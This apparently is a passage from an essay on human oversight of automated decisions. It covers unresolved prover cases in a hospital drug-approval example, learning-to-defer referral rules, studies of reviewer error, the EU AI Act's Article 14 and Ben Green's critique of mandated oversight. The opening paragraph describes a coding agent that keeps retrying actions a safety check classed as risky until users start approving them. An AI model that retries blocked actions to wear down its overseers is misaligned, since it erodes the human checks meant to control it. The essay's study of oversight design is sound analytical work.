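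Claude Code now asks the user for approval mainly when an automated check keeps blocking it. It resumes asking after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. Users get fewer requests, but they start approving commands when the agent has repeatedly tried something the check classed as risky.

### Whether unresolved cases are hard for people too

A case that a prover cannot resolve may be easy or hard for a person. Two of Amazon's solvers could not settle a small puzzle about text patterns that a person can solve by looking at it, but some of the false algebraic laws that took programs longest also took mathematicians months. The difficulty for a person depends largely on why the search failed, and there are three common reasons.

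| Why there is no verdict | Example | What the person needs | What may have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search is too long | The rules authorise the drug, but the proof takes an hour to find | The partial proof and the steps still missing | Usually only this decision |
| The rules contain a fault | The hospital's rule 2, which requires an endless chain of clinicians | The rule that keeps the search going, and authority to correct it | The rule, and every case it affects |
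| The rules never answered the question | No rule mentions the drug, so neither permission nor prohibition follows | The missing facts, the purpose of the rules and authority to decide | This decision, and perhaps a new rule |

When the search takes too long, a person can finish the part that the prover couldn't. Suppose a drug is authorised if a clinician prescribed it, the dose is below the limit and it doesn't interact with the patient's other drugs. If the prover has established the first two conditions, the pharmacist should only have to check for interactions. The pharmacist should also be able to start a second solver or give the prover more time. But a pharmacist who sees that two of the three conditions are met may think the drug is nearly approved, even though the third may be false.

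If the rules contain a fault, the system should send the urgent decision to the nurse and a separate report to whoever maintains the rules, since nurses normally can't rewrite them. The report should show which rule the prover kept applying and how many other searches ended the same way.

When the rules don't answer the question, the person has to make a new decision rather than complete a proof. To do that, they need facts outside the record and the authority to use their own judgement. A pharmacist who can call the prescriber has an advantage over the prover that a nurse lacks if the nurse has only the prover's record and may only press "approve" or "refuse".

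No program can always tell these three situations apart, but some tests help. The system can try to prove both that the drug is authorised and that it is forbidden. If a model finder produces a counterexample to each, the rules don't settle the question, and the person can stop looking for an answer in them. Checking in advance that the rules have at least one finite model would have exposed the fault in rule 2.

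People need to know which of these explanations are still possible. Otherwise a nurse may read "no answer found" as "probably not allowed", or assume that the computer is just slow and approve the request.

### Fitting referrals to people's actual errors

Learning to defer is a method for training a program to decide which cases to handle itself and which to give to a person. In the simplest version, every error costs the same. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the best possible rule, which is to refer a case $x$ if

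$$P(\text{person is right} \mid x) > \max_k P(\text{answer } k \text{ is right} \mid x).$$

Suppose a program gives its answer an 84% chance of being right in each of two cases. If nurses are right in 95% of cases like the first and 80% of cases like the second, the program should refer the first and decide the second itself. A nurse can do better than even a perfect program on the first case because the nurse may know things that $x$ leaves out. A fail-closed robot wouldn't act on its own answer in the second case, but it could use the same estimates to choose between a nurse and a pharmacist.

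The method depends on good estimates of people's errors, and referrals can change those errors. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed that common methods tend to refer lopsided sets of cases. In a collection of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training data. When three methods referred about a tenth of all the X-rays, they referred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones.

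Pesenti and colleagues then tested how lopsided referrals affect people. They analysed results from 226 participants, each of whom had to classify 150 pictures of galaxies, all referred by a program, as smooth or not smooth. Depending on the group, 90%, 50% or 10% of the galaxies were smooth, and nobody received feedback.

People did worst on whichever type was most common. They classified 79% of the smooth galaxies correctly when few of the pictures were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when nearly all were. Average accuracy over all pictures was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the other two. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically reliable, but the drop on the common type was very clear.

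A likely explanation is that people expected a mixture of answers. Similarly, students sometimes change a right answer on a multiple-choice test because they have chosen "B" too many times in a row. In the lopsided groups, the longer people had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched.

Most of the cases a prover leaves unresolved could easily have the same answer too. All the algebraic implications that Vampire left unresolved in Janota's tests were false. If a hospital's time-outs are similar, a pharmacist who has refused 30 requests in a row may approve the next one partly because another refusal seems unlikely. The pharmacist might also make the opposite mistake and overlook the one request in 30 that the rules permit. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies of airport security and breast cancer screening in which people missed rare targets.

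They suggest telling people that the mixture may be uneven. A hospital should also measure accuracy on the cases it refers. If pharmacists made 25 errors per 100 cases in a balanced test sample but 35 per 100 in real referrals, a hospital that relied on the test would refer too many cases. Even an error rate of 25% would be far too high in the earlier example, where referring a case at a belief of 0.68 was worthwhile only if people erred in fewer than about 5% of cases.

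Earlier experiments, which Pesenti and colleagues summarise, give further reasons to test the referral screen as well as the referral rule. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that people felt more capable and more satisfied when handling cases that a program had referred than when handling random ones. Bondi and colleagues (2022) found that people's answers shifted towards the program's prediction when they were shown it. Banerjee and colleagues (2024) object that the program leaves people to handle the hardest cases without help. A prover's partial proof could provide some of that help without making a prediction.

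### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 2026. Designers must build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
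- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

An amending law of July 2026, available from EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The later date would probably apply to a hospital robot if it counts as a medical device. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amending law also includes symbolic AI and expert systems in its list of AI types for assessment bodies, so using logic instead of machine learning wouldn't by itself exempt a robot from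 the Act.

Article 14 sets no response time, error rate or maximum number of cases per person. It was written mainly for systems whose output a person can accept or reverse, but an unresolved case has only a default action. Its requirement for a safe halt is relevant because a robot that suspends everything while a patient is in pain has arguably not halted safely.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions why the Act names automation bias and no other cognitive bias. It also argues that the way the Act divides responsibility between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it doesn't match the causes of the bias. For example, a supplier designs the referral screen and a hospital decides how many nurses are on duty, but either the design or the staffing can cause people to approve requests without thinking.

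For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. A second reviewer helps less than if errors were independent, because people tend to make mistakes on the same cases. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined people who labelled pictures, judged emotions in video clips or forecast events. Three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been with independent errors when labelling pictures, and 2.7 times as often in each of the other tasks. Three reviewers who each err in 10% of cases would all be wrong in one case in 1,000 if their errors were independent, but in about one in 370 if shared errors were 2.7 times as common.

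Forecasters who saw each other's forecasts had more errors in common than those who didn't, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. Reviewers should therefore decide before they see a colleague's answer, and giving them different sources of information may also help. In the hospital, one reviewer could read the record while another calls the prescriber.

### Green's objection to required oversight

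Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore give flawed or controversial algorithms undeserved legitimacy. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person.

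One of Green's examples is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced in 2013 after seeing a program's estimate of his risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores in 2016, partly because judges could exercise their own discretion and would receive written warnings about the program's limits. If judges can't tell when a score is wrong, that discretion protects defendants much less than the court assumed.

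The same thing could happen with a prover. A hospital whose rules produced 40 time-outs a day could call the system safe because "a nurse reviews every difficult case", though the nurse would have 25 seconds per case, could not correct the rules, and would be blamed for any mistake. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green makes a similar point about people who review automated decisions to ban email accounts and have many cases and a tight schedule.

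Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. If staff would have to override a rule repeatedly, it is better to fix the rule.

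Defenders of the AI Act can fairly reply that it doesn't rely on oversight alone, provided regulators enforce its other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist after a system has met those requirements. But this doesn't help if people think having a reviewer is enough. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter complains that too many people see oversight "as a panacea".

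Another reply is that better design can make people better overseers. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer in a test where they decided parole cases with an algorithm's advice. Other explanations have failed to reduce automation bias or have increased it, which is a reason to test each design. Green's proposal would already require this.

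Referral also differs from most of the oversight that Green criticises, in which a person approves a machine's recommendation. In a referred case the machine has no recommendation, so the person decides, often with information that the machine lacks. If nobody decides, the default action becomes final. Green's argument therefore seems to me stronger against a hospital that uses referral to excuse bad rules than against referral itself.

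A hospital could meet Green's demand for evidence by planting test cases with known answers among the real referrals, with a safeguard so that no decision on them reaches a patient. If staff wrongly approve 5% of forbidden requests, the chance that they reject all 59 planted ones is $0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$. Rejecting all 59 is therefore reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases. At one planted case a day, the first test takes two months and the second most of a year. The hospital would also need to include permitted requests, because staff who refused everything would otherwise pass.
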